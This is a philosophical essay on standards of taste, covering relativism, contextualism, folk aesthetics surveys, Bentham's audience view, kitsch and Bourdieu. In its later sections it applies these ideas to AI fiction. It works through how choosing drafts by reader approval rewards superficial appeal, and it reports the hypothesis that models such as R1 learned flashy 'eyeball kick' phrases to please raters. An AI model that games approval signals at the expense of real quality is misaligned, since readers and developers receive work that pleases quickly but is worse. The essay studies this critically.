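Both sentences can be true because they don't contradict each other. So the contextualist can no longer say that Ben denies what Ann asserts, which makes his "No" hard to explain. If Ann said "I'm hungry" and Ben replied "No, I'm not", she would think he had misheard her.

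One explanation is that speakers sometimes have other people's taste in mind. *Judge-Specific Sentences about Personal Taste, Indexical Contextualism, and Disagreement* distinguishes autocentric uses of a taste word, which we assess from the speaker's perspective, from exocentric uses, which we assess from someone else's. An editor of children's books might call an ending moving because it would move a seven-year-old. Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, also describe versions in which the relevant taste belongs to a group, such as the speaker and her audience. If Ann meant that the ending would move both of them, Ben's "No" makes sense because his own reaction shows that she is wrong, but then the disagreement is no longer faultless.

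In *Denial and retraction*, Zakkou (2019) concedes that replies like Ben's have caused trouble for contextualists and proposes a "superiority approach". Roughly, a speaker who calls something tasty also conveys that her standard is the better one, and her listener can object to that. But if neither standard is better, Ann and Ben have both conveyed something false.

David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell explain some of these disputes as negotiations over how to use a word. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing stories for an anthology of moving endings. They may agree about how a story's ending affected each of them and still disagree about whether that is enough to call it "moving". Barker (2013) argues in *Negotiating Taste* that if disagreements about taste concern the conversation itself, there is no need to make truth relative to a judge. This seems right about the anthology. It fits the original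 exchange less well if Ben felt nothing, because then he and Ann differ over more than how strong an effect must be to count as "moving". And if they are arguing about how people *ought* to use the word, one of them may be wrong about that.

### Truth relative to a judge

Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, keeps the contradiction. If one person says that roller coasters are fun and another says they aren't, Lasersohn holds that the second denies exactly what the first asserts. The thing they assert and deny is the same for everyone, but whether it is true varies from person to person. Let p be the claim that the ending is moving:

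p is true relative to judge J if and only if the ending is moving to J.

The context supplies the judge, who is normally the speaker. So a claim can be true relative to Ann while its denial is true relative to Ben. Lasersohn therefore allows contradictory claims to both be true, but not relative to the same judge.

The philosopher Max Kölbel had already defended a very similar position in 2002, as Lasersohn acknowledges. On Kölbel's relativism, a person makes a mistake if she believes something that isn't true from her own perspective. Ann would do this if she persuaded herself, because all her friends had cried, that the ending was moving when by her own taste it wasn't. Neither she nor Ben has done this, so neither is at fault. Kölbel (2020) defends this kind of judge-dependence for aesthetic judgments but finds the parallel argument about moral judgments much less clear-cut.

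However, one person can deny what another asserts without the two disagreeing. Some philosophers think that "It is raining" expresses the same proposition every day, which is true on some days and false on others. On this view, if Ann says it on a wet Monday and Ben denies it on a dry Tuesday, he has denied what she asserted, but they don't disagree about the weather. Lasersohn and Kölbel have to explain why people with different tastes disagree when Ann and Ben don't.

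### Truth relative to whoever is assessing

The philosopher John MacFarlane answers this by making the truth of a claim depend on the taste of the person assessing it:

p, as asserted in situation c1 and assessed from situation c2, is true if and only if the ending is moving by the taste of the assessor in c2.

Each claim is true when the person who made it is the assessor and false when the other person is. Ann and Ben have a real conflict because nobody can correctly assess both claims as true. In the weather case, by contrast, anyone who knows the weather can agree that Ann was right on Monday and Ben was right on Tuesday.

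This solution weakens the claim that neither reader is mistaken. Ann cannot say "We're both right", because from her position Ben has said something false. MacFarlane can still call Ben faultless in the sense that he followed the rule for making assertions, which is to assert only what is true as assessed from one's own situation at the time. That excuses Ben for his assertion, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks both readers are right about the ending.

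MacFarlane also holds that a speaker must retract an earlier claim if it isn't true as assessed from her present situation. As a child he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, and he now thinks he was wrong. If someone reminded him of the remark, he says, he would retract it rather than explain that he only meant they were tasty to him then. Suppose Ann rereads the novel ten years later and the ending does not move her.

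| Theory | What Ann asserted ten years ago | Can she now truly say "What I said was false"? | Must she take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | The ending is moving by the taste she had then | No | No |
| Truth relative to a person | The ending is moving | Probably not, because it was moving to her at the time | No |
| Truth relative to a taste, with no rule about retraction | The ending is moving | Yes, because it isn't moving by her present taste | No |
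| MacFarlane's theory | The ending is moving | Yes | Yes |

Dinges and Zakkou draw the contrast between a person and a taste. Ann is the same person she was ten years ago, so if truth is relative to persons, looking back at that time also means going by her reaction then.

### Expressivism and realism

An expressivist thinks Ann is expressing a feeling, much as if she had said "Wow!", and is not making a claim that could be true or false. Contradictory claims still cannot both be true, but on this view she and Ben haven't made any. Their attitudes clash, and Ann can try to end the clash by changing Ben's attitude. She might point out an echo of the first chapter, as Sibley's critic would, hoping he will be moved once he notices it.

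Expressivism explains a simple exchange like theirs better than longer sentences. Someone who hasn't read the novel can say, "If the ending is moving, the film should keep it", without expressing any feeling about the ending. If she then learns from Ann that it is moving, she can infer that the film should keep it. An expressivist has to explain what "moving" means after "if", and why the inference works if Ann's remark was only an exclamation. In the 1960s, Peter Geach raised the same difficulty for expressivism about ethics.

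A realist gives up the claim that neither is mistaken. If the ending really is moving, Ben has missed something. He may still be blameless, like a doctor misled by a test that has never failed before. Realists therefore don't have to make truth relative to anyone to explain why we don't want to criticise Ben. But they have to say what a careful reader could have missed twice. Zangwill and the philosopher Noël Carroll also argue that common sense supports realism, because people who disagree about beauty take one side to be right and the other wrong, and realism explains this best.

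### Asking people who is right

In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, Cova and Pain (2012) tested whether people think this way. Thirty participants in Paris each read fifteen short stories in which two friends from different cultures, Agathe and Ulrich, disagree. Nine stories concerned beauty, including that of a nightingale's song and the *Mona Lisa*. Three concerned facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three concerned matters like whether pasta with ketchup is good. Participants could answer that one friend was right and the other wasn't, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness.

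Participants said that one friend was right much more often when the disagreement was about facts than when it was about beauty, and their answers about beauty did not differ significantly from their answers about ketchup. The results were similar when thirty more people read stories about ugliness. Twenty people also imagined someone rejecting a work of art that they found beautiful, and only two said that one person would be right and the other wrong.

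These samples were small and consisted mostly of students. In the stories about Agathe and Ulrich, the answer that denied correctness also said that everyone is entitled to his own opinion, which may have attracted people who only wanted to be polite. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, dropped that phrase and questioned 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something very beautiful and then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said only one of the two was correct, 41% said both were, and 52% said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia.

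That answer came from 11% of participants who failed all three puzzles designed to catch hasty thinkers, but only 5% of those who solved all three, so it wasn't simply the result of thinking harder. The researchers didn't measure how much participants knew about art, so they couldn't tell whether practised critics would answer differently.

The question had another weakness. If Ann says that she *finds* an ending moving and Ben says that he doesn't, even a realist can say that both are correct. The researchers therefore ran two follow-ups in the United States. In one, 13% of people thought that only one party to a dispute about a painting was correct, compared with 70% for a dispute about whether a distant tower was round. In the other, one person said "This painting is beautiful" and the other replied that it wasn't, and 23% thought that only one of them was correct. The dispute about the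 tower plainly has a right answer, yet only 70% thought that just one party was correct, so the method probably misses some people who believe a dispute has a right answer. If it missed the same proportion in the painting dispute, the true figure would be about a third, which is still a minority.

These results are awkward for MacFarlane as well as for realists. On his theory, a woman who finds a painting beautiful should say that she is correct and the person who denies it is not. A contextualist would expect people to answer "both are correct", and "neither" is closer to expressivism. Since 54% of East Asians chose "both" and 69% of South Americans chose "neither", contextualism and expressivism both fail to describe what people everywhere think.

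Hume might object that none of these questions compared two works of very different merit, the way he compared Ogilby with Milton. Cova and Pain cite an experiment by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley that made similar comparisons. Participants classified "Shakespeare was a better writer than is Dan Brown" as true, false, or just an opinion or attitude, and 84% called it an opinion or attitude. For a comparison of Miles Davis with Britney Spears, the figure was 96%. These results make Hume's remark that nobody pays attention to Ogilby's admirers look less secure. But people can hold mistaken opinions, so calling a verdict an opinion does not commit anyone to the view that all tastes are equal.

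Such answers are good evidence of what people think they are claiming, but they cannot show whether people are right about it. Cova and colleagues have undermined the argument that realism must be true because it explains a belief nearly everyone holds, though they don't claim to have refuted realism itself. The results also count against Kant's description of how people use the word "beautiful", but not against his view that a person who demands agreement may have a right to it.

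What people say about arguments may also differ from how they argue. Someone may say that neither person in a disagreement is correct, then spend an evening trying to convince a friend that a film is bad. A realist will say her behaviour shows that she believes in correctness, though she denies it when asked. Cova and colleagues reply that she may only be trying to change her friend's attitude, and that a realist who attributes a hidden belief to her must explain why she denies it. A questionnaire can't settle this, because both sides predict the same answers.

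### Whether people take taste claims back

MacFarlane's rule about retraction is easier to test, because it predicts what speakers will say when their tastes change. In experiments by Kneer, participants read about John, who says at age five that fish sticks are delicious but no longer likes them twenty years later. His sister then says either that his old claim was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants rated their agreement with her from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), averaging 2.24 for the first statement and 2.77 for the second. Results were similar for a story about sandcastles and for one about salmon in which only a few weeks had passed. The salmon result suggests that people weren't just excusing a child's remark from long ago.

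A further experiment with 297 people added cases in which the speaker's taste had not changed.

| The speaker, who once called the thing delicious or fun | Average agreement that the claim was false | Average agreement that the speaker is required to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and still likes it | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then but no longer does | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Never liked it | 5.96 | 4.25 |

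If people assessed old claims by present tastes, they would rate a speaker who had stopped liking fish sticks nearly the same as one who had never liked them. When asked whether his claim was false, participants instead rated him nearly the same as one who still liked them, as contextualism predicts. The retraction results are harder to use against MacFarlane in particular, because participants were undecided even about whether speakers had to take back claims that had been false all along. Kneer concludes that no rule requires people to retract assertions, but the wording may also have affected the answers, since "You are required to take that back" is a strange thing to say to one's brother about fish sticks. Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, identify two problems in MacFarlane's account of why retraction evidence matters and use a revised account to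 reassess Kneer's findings.

Dinges and Zakkou got a less clear result. They asked participants to imagine changing their minds about a bubblegum called Yumble and then hearing a friend quote their earlier verdict. Participants rated how likely they would be to reply "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty" or "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty". Both replies scored close to the middle of the scale. People were somewhat more willing to call their old claim false when they imagined having disliked the gum at first. Dinges and Zakkou suggest that taste claims have both a contextualist and a relativist reading, and that people switch between them.

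Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, objects that the contextualist reply "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds confused. When he replaced its second sentence with "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty", the average likelihood of giving the contextualist reply rose above 80 out of 100, and that of the relativist reply fell below 25. When another group could choose one reply or neither, more than three-quarters chose the contextualist one and fewer than a tenth the relativist one. Some of them may have chosen it for its new second sentence, which is true on either theory. In a third version, both replies mentioned past and present tastes, and participants again strongly preferred the contextualist one. But both replies now used the phrase "tasty to me", which is how a contextualist reads "tasty", so the relativist reply sounded almost self-contradictory.

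The experiments favour contextualism about food, though less strongly than the largest differences suggest. None of them asked about novels, where people may retract more readily. If Ann decides ten years later that the ending is sentimental, she might well say, "I was wrong about it". That would not necessarily support MacFarlane's theory. If she has learned to recognise sentimentality, she may be retracting because she thinks she now reads better, which a realist would also expect. To test the theory on novels, researchers would need cases in which a reader's taste has changed but her skill has not.

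### What a relativist can still criticise

Even if truth about taste is relative, it doesn't follow that everyone's taste is equally good. The claim that Ann's taste is no better than Ben's is itself an evaluation, so a relativist who thinks that evaluations are true only relative to a standard can't assert it from a neutral position. By Ann's standard, Ben's taste may well be worse than hers, and she can consistently say so while admitting that he would say the same about her.

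A relativist can also criticise Ben in terms he would have to accept. If he was unmoved because he thought the heroine had survived, he misread the last page. Cova and Pain compare this to anger that rests on a false belief. We can call such anger unwarranted without supposing that anger is true or false, because the person would not feel it if he knew the facts. They also describe friends who don't laugh at a pun until someone explains it. Explaining a joke or an ending can give a person good reason to change his mind, even if there is no universal fact about whether it is funny or moving.

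Ben can also be inconsistent. If he condemns coincidences in every novel except those by his friends, Ann can appeal to his own standard, as Hume's critic does with the mixed metaphor. If his verdict changes every time he reads the same page, it is a poor guide even to his own taste. On some of the theories that Dinges and Zakkou describe, a person's standard can be what an idealised version of that person would enjoy. Ben could then be sincere and still wrong about his own standard.

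These criticisms can show that some judges are much better than others. An admirer of Ogilby who would prefer Milton if he had read more epic poetry is mistaken by his own standards. But if he has read widely, knows the facts, judges consistently and still prefers Ogilby, a relativist has no further criticism that he must accept. On MacFarlane's theory, he and Milton's admirers can each truly call the other wrong. A realist would insist that one side is missing something, though she can't show that side what it is without a further test. Researchers can measure how often practised readers still disagree after such checks. If they often do, a developer may have reason to train a model that writes for Ben on his own ratings.

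## The view that actual audiences decide, and the objection from kitsch

Training a model on Ben's own ratings means letting his enjoyment decide what it should write for him. The audience view extends this to everyone. It holds that a work is good to the extent that its actual audience enjoys it, whether or not they have any of the qualifications Hume asked for.

### Push-pin and poetry

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, defended the view in *The Rationale of Reward*, a work based on manuscripts from the 1770s. He argued that the arts are valuable exactly in proportion to the pleasure they give. He wrote that, "prejudice apart", the children's game of push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry, and worth more if it gave more pleasure. John Stuart Mill later quoted him as saying that push-pin is as good as poetry when the quantity of pleasure is equal,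 which is more cautious than what Bentham wrote. Bentham even thought push-pin had two advantages over poetry. Everybody can play it, while only a few people enjoy poetry, and the game is always innocent, while poets stir up passions with falsehoods.

Bentham held that a taste is bad only if it leads to harm, and he compared critics to a host who spoils his guests' appetite. The essayist Joseph Addison had ridiculed acrostics, puppet shows and poems printed in the shape of eggs. Readers who accepted his verdict lost some harmless pleasures, and those who didn't risked their friends' contempt. Hume had praised the Duke of Buckingham for reforming the taste of his age with a comedy that mocked the most popular plays. Bentham asked what good the comedy had done, since audiences lost plays they enjoyed and their authors lost their livelihoods.

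The case for letting actual audiences decide is stronger than it may seem. If people read stories for enjoyment, a story that readers enjoy has done its job, and a critic who says they shouldn't enjoy it needs to name something else they came for. The critic also can't know better than they do whether they are enjoying it. A publisher can find evidence of enjoyment without first identifying the true judges, by counting how many readers finish a book, buy the sequel or return to it ten years later. But such counts also reflect what other people were already reading.

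The view needs a way to combine different people's responses. Suppose a thousand people mildly enjoy one poem and fifty people adore another. Bentham would add up all the pleasure, so a poem in a language with few speakers would be at a disadvantage however much they loved it. Taking the average pleasure per reader avoids this, but a poem with only one reader, who loved it, might then come first. Bentham's total makes sense for comparing pastimes that a government might encourage, which was his purpose, but it is less plausible as a measure of how good a poem is.

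The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy proposed a different test in *What Is Art?* (1898). He used the word "infection" for the way an artist uses words, sounds or images to make other people feel what the artist has felt. He thought that the stronger the infection, the better the art, leaving aside whether the feeling is worthy. He describes coming home depressed and being cheered up at once by peasant women singing to celebrate his daughter's wedding. The same evening, a fine musician played a late Beethoven sonata, but Tolstoy wasn't moved by it. He concluded that the women's song was real art and the sonata wasn't.

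Tolstoy gives Bentham only limited support. He denied that pleasure is the purpose of art, just as he denied that it is the purpose of food. He also thought that fashionable audiences could no longer tell art from its counterfeits, which include works that merely startle the senses. He therefore trusted only the actual audiences he considered uncorrupted, which brings back Hume's problem of deciding who is a sound judge.

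### What is supposed to be wrong with kitsch

Kitsch is work, such as a painting of a kitten with enormous wet eyes, that wins easy, immediate approval through stock subjects and emotions. It is a problem for the audience view because many people enjoy it, but many experienced viewers think it is bad.

In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), Clement Greenberg imagines a Russian peasant choosing between a Picasso and a dramatic scene by the realist painter Ilya Repin, and expects him to choose the Repin. A cultivated viewer gets something from the Picasso by reflecting on its lines and colours, but Repin has built the effect into the picture, so the peasant doesn't have to work for it. Greenberg calls this predigested art. His argument assumes that art is better when the viewer has to work at it. That is sometimes true, but nobody thinks a clear sentence would be better if it were harder to understand.

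The philosopher Tomáš Kulka gave a more exact account in *Kitsch and Art* (1996), with three conditions:

1. The work depicts a subject that is already charged with stock emotions.
2. Viewers can identify the subject instantly and without effort.
3. The work does not substantially enrich their associations with the subject.

The kitten painting meets all three conditions. People already find kittens touching, they can see at once that it is a kitten, and they learn nothing new about kittens or about being touched by them. A cubist kitten would fail the second condition. Many good paintings meet the first two. A mother with a sick child, for example, is both moving and easy to recognise. The third condition is therefore mainly what distinguishes kitsch from good painting. Kulka thinks that the appeal of kitsch comes from its subject rather than from what the artist has done with it.

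This suggests an experiment that Bentham could accept, which is to replace the painting with a competent photograph of a similar kitten and see whether the owner minds. If she likes the photograph just as much, the painter contributed very little to her pleasure. But the result might vary with the viewer. A stock sunset may change how a child thinks about the sea if she has never seen a painting of it, but is less likely to affect her grandmother, who has seen many such paintings. Kulka's third condition may therefore depend on what a viewer has already seen, so the same picture could be kitsch for the grandmother but not for the child.

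In *On Kitsch and Sentimentality* (1991), Robert Solomon asks why critics find tender feelings so embarrassing. Some critics charge that sentimental art manipulates people. Solomon replies that other art also sets out to move people, and that they often choose it for this reason. Critics also charge that sentimentality distorts the world by leaving out what is unpleasant. But every emotion is selective. A man in love dwells on his wife's good qualities, and an angry man dwells on an insult, yet we don't usually conclude that love is a mistake. Solomon suspects that much of the contempt for kitsch is really distrust of emotion.

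He seems right that there is nothing wrong with being moved by a painting of a kitten. His defence works less well against Kulka, who can agree that the feeling is harmless and still say that the painter deserves little credit for it. It also doesn't answer a reader who wept at a novel and felt cheated the next morning. Her complaint is about her own enjoyment, so even Bentham would have to take it seriously.

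### America's most wanted painting

In December 1993 Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two artists who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, commissioned a poll to find out what Americans wanted from a painting. According to the Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, a market research firm interviewed a random sample of 1,001 adults by telephone, typically for 24 minutes. The *List of USA Survey Results* reports that 88% preferred outdoor scenes to indoor ones and 60% wanted paintings to look realistic. Blue was the favourite colour of 44%, and 49% chose lakes, rivers and oceans as the most appealing outdoor scene. Three-quarters took a view close to Bentham's, that a painting can just be something a person likes to look at, while 19% wanted it to serve some higher goal.

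Komar and Melamid then painted the winners. The Irish Times' *All in the best possible taste* describes the result, *America's Most Wanted*, as a blue lake with George Washington, some deer and three fully clothed people out for a stroll, and calls it "a compositional mess". The philosopher Arthur Danto could not imagine anyone enjoying it, least of all the people whose taste it was supposed to reflect. He said, "Conjunction can be displeasing even if the conjuncts are pleasing." People who want wild animals and people who want George Washington don't want a picture of both.

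Combining the most popular answers can produce a painting that few people want. In the poll, 88% wanted an outdoor scene, 60% wanted realism, 71% simplicity and 66% soft curves, and 44% wanted mainly blue, far more than chose any other colour. If answers to different questions were unrelated, only about 11% of people would want all five features, the product of these shares. The real figure would be higher if the same people tended to like all five. Some of the preferences also conflict. Although 71% wanted a painting to be as simple as possible, the one made from the results includes a president, a family outing and wildlife.

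Even the painting's size may partly reflect how the answers were combined. Newspapers reported that 67% of Americans wanted a painting the size of a dishwasher. The published list gives that figure after noting that 41% preferred larger paintings, and the percentages for the large sizes add up to 95%. The pollsters seem to have asked this question only of people who had already said they wanted a large painting. If so, about 27% of the sample chose the dishwasher size.

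ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book* recounts that Komar asked at a public discussion whether, if he ate one chicken and Melamid ate none, statistics would show that each had eaten half a chicken. Individual wishes were much more specific than the average. At one of the artists' forums, a first-grader named Maya wanted a picture of herself and her friend Diana playing in a big field, and a vet named Bob wanted Yankee Stadium at night with Mickey Mantle at bat.

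None of this refutes the audience view, which concerns how much people enjoy finished works, not how they answer questions about parts of works. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the poll was "a very clumsy tool" and that perhaps people have to be shown pictures, because they can't say in advance what they want. When he and Komar worked next to a carpet warehouse in New Jersey, a passer-by offered $1,000 for a painting that Melamid called normal, elite and not at all kitschy. He also said that Americans trust one another to choose a president but not to judge a picture, and that nobody could prove the poll's painting was worse than one by a successful New York artist. Danto's remark is itself a guess about how audiences would respond, and checking it would require hanging *America's Most Wanted* beside other paintings and asking people which they liked best.

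People in other countries mostly preferred the same kind of landscape. Seemel (2026), in *Komar and Melamid's Handmade Version of AI-generated Art*, lists eleven countries in the project, from Iceland to Kenya, and only Holland preferred abstract work. Dissanayake, in *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste*, connects the American painting with research on evolved preferences for natural surroundings, which would have helped our ancestors decide where to live. The philosopher Denis Dutton also favoured an evolutionary explanation and, Siedell reports, rejected Danto's, which was that people everywhere had seen the same calendars. The polls can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since both predict that people who own calendars will prefer pictures with lakes. Prospect's *Can evolution explain aesthetics?* criticises accounts like Dutton's as partly just-so stories, which start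 from what people like now and work backwards to a cause.

### Gulls, rats and caricatures

Experiments on animals provide better evidence that evolved tastes can mislead. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks different models and counted their pecks. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip, which looks nothing like a gull, drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also reported that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own.

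Such exaggerated cues are called supernormal stimuli. The usual explanation is that chicks evolved a simple rule, roughly to peck at long, thin things with red and strong contrast on them. In a nest, a parent's bill fits that rule best. Chicks never encountered banded rods while the rule was evolving, so natural selection never removed the preference for them.

Scott Alexander applies much the same idea to taste in a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His small children love sparkles, smiling animals and orange juice that gets 90% of its calories from sugar. He thinks such things appeal to urges that may be innate, and that almost anyone can make them. He argues that bad taste consists of tricks that are easy for an unskilled artist, impress an untrained audience and become so common that experienced people tire of them.

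The comparison with gulls misses a difference that matters to Bentham. Pecking is for getting food, so a chick that pecks at a rod goes hungry, but if looking at pictures is for pleasure, a person who enjoys a picture of a sparkling unicorn has got the pleasure she was looking for. To show that she has made a mistake, a critic has to say what the unicorn fails to give her. In the case of juice it is nutrition, and in the case of pictures it might be lasting pleasure or some understanding of the subject, but we can't learn that from the biology.

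In *The Science of Art* (1999), the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein used a related effect, called peak shift, to explain art. A rat rewarded for choosing a rectangle over a square will respond even more strongly to a longer, thinner rectangle than to the original. Ramachandran and Hirstein argued that artists do something similar. A caricaturist finds how Richard Nixon's face differs from the average face and exaggerates the differences, so the drawing looks more like Nixon than his real face does. They similarly explained the exaggerated hips and breasts of Indian bronze goddesses.

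Critics replied that this explains too little about art. The philosopher John Hyman objected that it explains at most why viewers find a certain kind of figure attractive, and doesn't account for the sculpture as a work of art. Plenty of paintings, such as a quiet interior by Vermeer, don't seem to exaggerate anything. The two effects also have different causes, since the rat learned its preference by comparing two shapes and the chick needed no such training. The most serious difficulty for anyone who wants a standard of taste is that exaggeration explains the appeal of a greeting-card kitten at least as well as that of a bronze goddess. Peak shift may help explain why people respond to both, but not why one would be better.

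### Choosing the most approved of sixteen drafts

Suppose readers approve of a story partly for its quality and partly for its superficial appeal, and we can't tell from a vote how much each contributed. A developer has a model write sixteen drafts of a story and keeps the one that readers approve of most. How much better is that draft than the average one?

Suppose that quality and superficial appeal vary independently among drafts and are both normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 3 for superficial appeal. One point is then one standard deviation of quality.

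1. The variances of independent quantities add, so approval has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.
2. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen draft's approval is therefore about 3.5 points above average.
3. Quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in approval, so on average it accounts for a quarter of those points. Quality rises by about 0.9 and cheap appeal by about 2.6.

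Three-quarters of what the developer's readers noticed was superficial appeal. She has gained only half of the 1.77 points she would have gained by choosing directly for quality.

So far, superficial appeal has not lowered a story's quality. But too much of it can make a story worse. If each point of superficial appeal takes half a point off the story's quality while readers vote as before, the chosen draft is worse on average than one picked at random. If each point takes off a third of a point instead, the two are equally good on average, however many drafts there are. It may be more realistic to assume that only an excess does harm. The last column below shows the results if superficial appeal does no harm up to two points above average and each further point takes one point off quality.

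| Drafts to choose from | Rise in quality if appeal is harmless | Rise in cheap appeal | Change in quality if every point of appeal costs half a point | Change in quality if only the excess does damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 3.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

In the last column, choosing among four drafts improves the story, choosing among sixteen helps less, and choosing among sixty-four makes it worse. A developer who tested the method on a few drafts would see it work and might then increase the number of drafts until it did harm. Training a model to score highly on approval can optimize for approval much more strongly than choosing among sixty-four drafts does.

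Bentham could reject the assumption that quality and approval differ, which the arithmetic relies on and so can't prove. If quality simply is approval, the best of sixteen drafts is 3.5 points better and there is no problem. But Bentham also thought that the value of a pleasure depends partly on how long it lasts and whether it leads to others. He could therefore let "quality" stand for the enjoyment a story gives over a whole reading and afterwards, and "cheap appeal" for the extra enjoyment of the first minute. The numbers would stay the same. On this reading, audiences still decide what is good, and the objection from kitsch is about whether they were asked too early.

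### Eyeball kicks

The blogger nostalgebraist describes what may be a case of this in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a post about the fiction that DeepSeek's R1 model writes. He uses the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy stylistic move that grabs the reader at once. In one example, a jar of a man's laughter shatters and the sound lies on the floor "like liquid amber". In *AI can't write good fiction*, Justis Mills asks R1 for a story that a leading magazine of very short fiction might accept. The story opens with a woman whose shadow has come loose from her feet and coiled under the kitchen table like a snake made of smoke.

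Many of these images follow a formula of joining something abstract, such as laughter or grief, to something tangible. They also reuse a small set of words like "echo", "whisper" and "heartbeat". Alexander says such a phrase sounds literary for half a second, until the reader notices that it means very little. He admits that some of R1's images make sense, and that they grate mainly because another one appears every three sentences.

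Alexander thinks lightly trained raters approved of such phrases, and a model of limited ability learned a few simple tricks for pleasing them. He says only that R1 and a similar experimental model from OpenAI were "likely" trained on such ratings, and he doesn't test the explanation. He does offer a suggestive comparison with a Kenyan writer who, when accused of sounding like ChatGPT, replied that his school had drilled him to open essays with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", because examiners gave marks for it. Alexander thinks the styles are similar because both came from pressure to impress quickly. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern also attributes the sameness of models' writing to training on preferences.

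There are reasons for doubt. DeepSeek reports that much of R1's reinforcement learning used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and that reward models based on preferences came later. The model could also have learned its images from fiction in its training data, or from examples of good answers that developers trained it to imitate.

Two studies from 2025 tested parts of the hypothesis. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward imitated the rating procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words that models overuse, such as "delve". *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, found that when raters had marked two answers as equally correct, people tended to favour the one that a language model considered more probable. Both results support the idea that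 ratings reward familiar wording. Neither study counted eyeball kicks or tested whether readers of fiction vote for them. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on quick votes and the other on the votes of people who had read each story twice, and compare how many kicks each copy used.

Even that experiment could miss part of the problem, because raters usually compare two texts at a time. The first story about a loose shadow may deserve a rater's vote, but a rater who never sees the next nine can't tell that the model keeps repeating the idea. Wang (2026), in *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, reports that almost every writer she knows feels some revulsion at stock phrases of this sort. Those writers have read a great deal of machine prose, whereas a rater who has read only two samples may sincerely enjoy the same phrases. A developer who accepts the audience view could address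 this by showing each rater twenty stories by the same model and asking whether she wants to read another.

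## The view that taste marks social position and institutions confer value

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked where people's enjoyment comes from, which Bentham had taken as given, asking only how much of it there was. Bourdieu argued that people learn their tastes from their families and schools, that tastes therefore vary with class, and that the upper classes treat their own tastes as a sign of personal merit. If he is right, a professor's ranking of *Middlemarch* above *The Da Vinci Code* may reflect her upbringing more than the quality of the two novels.

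### Bourdieu's survey

In 1963 Bourdieu's team questioned 692 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town. A second round in 1967 and 1968 brought the total to 1,217. The interviewers asked about furniture, clothes, meals, singers and painters, and had people pick their favourites from a list of sixteen pieces of music. They also asked whether a photograph of a sunset, a first communion, cabbages or a car crash would be beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly.

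The answers correlated most strongly with education, then with the father's occupation. Manual workers often chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* waltz, while university teachers and artists were much more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Among people with the same qualifications, the father's occupation mattered more in areas that schools don't teach, such as furniture and food, which suggests that people absorb part of their taste at home.

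Bourdieu used the term "cultural capital" for the knowledge, manners and qualifications that bring a person advantages, much as money does. Parents can pass it on without seeming to give their children anything. A girl who grows up among paintings can later talk about them at a job interview, and the interviewer may mistake her ease for intelligence.

Bourdieu challenged Kant's view that a person judging beauty has to set aside her own wants. He argued that such detachment comes easily to people who have never had to worry about money, and he treated it as a habit of their class. When his interviewers showed people a photograph of an old woman's gnarled hands, manual workers tended to pity her and mention arthritis. Some better-educated people called the hands a symbol of toil or said they were reminded of a servant in Flaubert. In a postscript on Kant, Bourdieu also traced critics' disgust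 at easy art to their wish to stand apart from the people who enjoy it.

Bourdieu's survey recorded what people *said* they liked, and some may have named whatever sounded cultivated. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, asked participants about Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up. About 14% said they had heard of it, and another 2% said they knew it well. Such false claims would not surprise Bourdieu, but they mean his figures may partly measure what people think they ought to like. He also left farmers out of his analysis because his questions suited them so poorly. His questionnaire measured people's familiarity with educated culture better than it measured what people without that familiarity enjoyed.

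### Making something art and making it good

Philosophers had already given institutions a role in art, but to explain what makes something art. Arthur Danto wrote "The Artworld" in 1964 after seeing Andy Warhol's copies of Brillo soap pad cartons, which looked almost the same as the ones in supermarket stockrooms. Danto concluded that what made only Warhol's cartons art was a background of art theory and knowledge of art history, which he called an artworld, and not anything visible. George Dickie turned a related idea into a definition in the 1970s. In his early version, a work of art is an artefact on which someone acting for the artworld has conferred the status of "candidate for appreciation". On this view, a urinal can become art when Marcel Duchamp submits it to an exhibition.

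Neither theory implies that institutions make anything good. A candidate for appreciation may fail to earn it, and Dickie wanted a definition that covered bad art too. The claim that a novel is good *because* publishers, schools and critics treat it as good is much stronger and needs its own argument.

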